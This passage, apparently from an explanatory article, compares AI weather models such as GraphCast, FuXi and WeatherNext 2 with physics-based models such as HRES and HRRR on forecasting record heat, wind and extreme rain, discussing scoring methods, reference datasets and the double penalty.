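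HRES's advantage is more robust for wind. It had the smallest error on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset identified the records or measured the errors. Against ERA5, FuXi had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.24 for wind, while HRES had 0.25 and 0.43. FuXi therefore has the higher F1 (0.36 to 0.32), but HRES has the higher F2 (0.38 to 0.28), because F2 gives more weight to misses.

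The choice of reference also affects the AI ensembles. When *Beyond the record* switched to the operational analysis, the three AI ensembles trained without operational data mostly fell behind the physics ensemble on heat just above the old record, though most regained the lead at larger margins above it. WeatherNext 2, which Google fine-tuned on that analysis, kept a large lead on ordinary temperatures. Wessel and colleagues made the opposite switch, to ERA5, and their two operational AI ensembles then had worse Brier scores for record heat than the physics ensemble three days ahead, but better ones three and a half days ahead. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5 and did worst when scored against the operational analysis.

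To help settle the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations and defined records relative to each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence in the dispute that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than physics models. The station data aren't fully independent, since both reconstructions use them, but neither AI model trained on them directly.

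### Extreme rain: how large an area to compare

A heavy shower may cover only a few kilometres, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with temperature. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared a version of GraphCast with 0.25° cells to HRRR, a US physical model with 3 km cells. The study scored 32 months of forecasts of six-hour rain totals at US weather stations, made up to 48 hours ahead, using the threshold-weighted CRPS for amounts in the top 1% of the local climate.

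They scored each model twice. They first used only the forecast for the cell at the station, then treated all the forecasts in the surrounding area as equally likely, much as a forecaster reads a rain map.

| Area around the station | All rain amounts | Extreme rain |
|---|---|---|
| One cell of each model | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| Similar areas (about 21 × 27 km or 63 × 81 km) | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

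GraphCast ranks first on extreme rain in the single-cell comparison, even though it forecasts heavy rain much less often than stations record it. HRRR forecasts heavy rain about as often as it occurs, but often in slightly the wrong place, which counts as both a miss and a false alarm (the double penalty). So a proper score for extremes can rank the smoother model first when each model gives only one value. Comparing the models over similar areas is fairer to HRRR.

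Loveday and Hertneky also recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression to compare discrimination. HRRR, the physical model, was better at extreme rain six hours ahead, possibly because its starting conditions include radar data, though the researchers didn't test this. From 24 hours on, GraphCast was slightly ahead with the larger area, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

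### What each side can still say

Zhang and colleagues' best reply is that they tested the forecasts as the models issue them. Someone who reads 38 °C on a GraphCast map doesn't get a recalibrated probability, and 38 °C is a poor guide on a day that reaches 42 °C. Their precision–recall curves also allow for different cutoffs, and HRES still did better. Selecting days because they set records makes any average forecast look too cool, but it should make a physical run look equally too cool. HRES's smaller errors on wind records, and its advantage at short lead times after recalibration, don't depend on ERA5.

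Critics of Zhang and colleagues can answer that forecasting centres don't have to rely on a single forecast temperature. An ensemble can give a record a 20% chance even when its average is well below the record, and a user with a low probability cutoff can act on that. By this standard, AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on record heat in 2022, including at weather stations. Their heat results also depend heavily on the reference, which Zhang and colleagues changed along with the model in their main analysis.

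Both sets of results can be right because they come from different models. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast, while most of the evidence favoring AI for record-breaking weather comes from newer ensembles or from recalibrated forecasts. The ensemble results come from a single year and are strongest for heat. They don't show that AI ensembles are better for record wind, and they don't cover record rain. They also don't isolate the effect of issuing probabilities, because the newer models differ in design, training data and starting conditions as well.

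Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Given the later ensemble results, this is too broad a claim about the accuracy of heat forecasts. But most AI models do still depend on physics-based systems, which produce the analysis they start from. According to Physics World, the group is now running its tests on probabilistic AI models.
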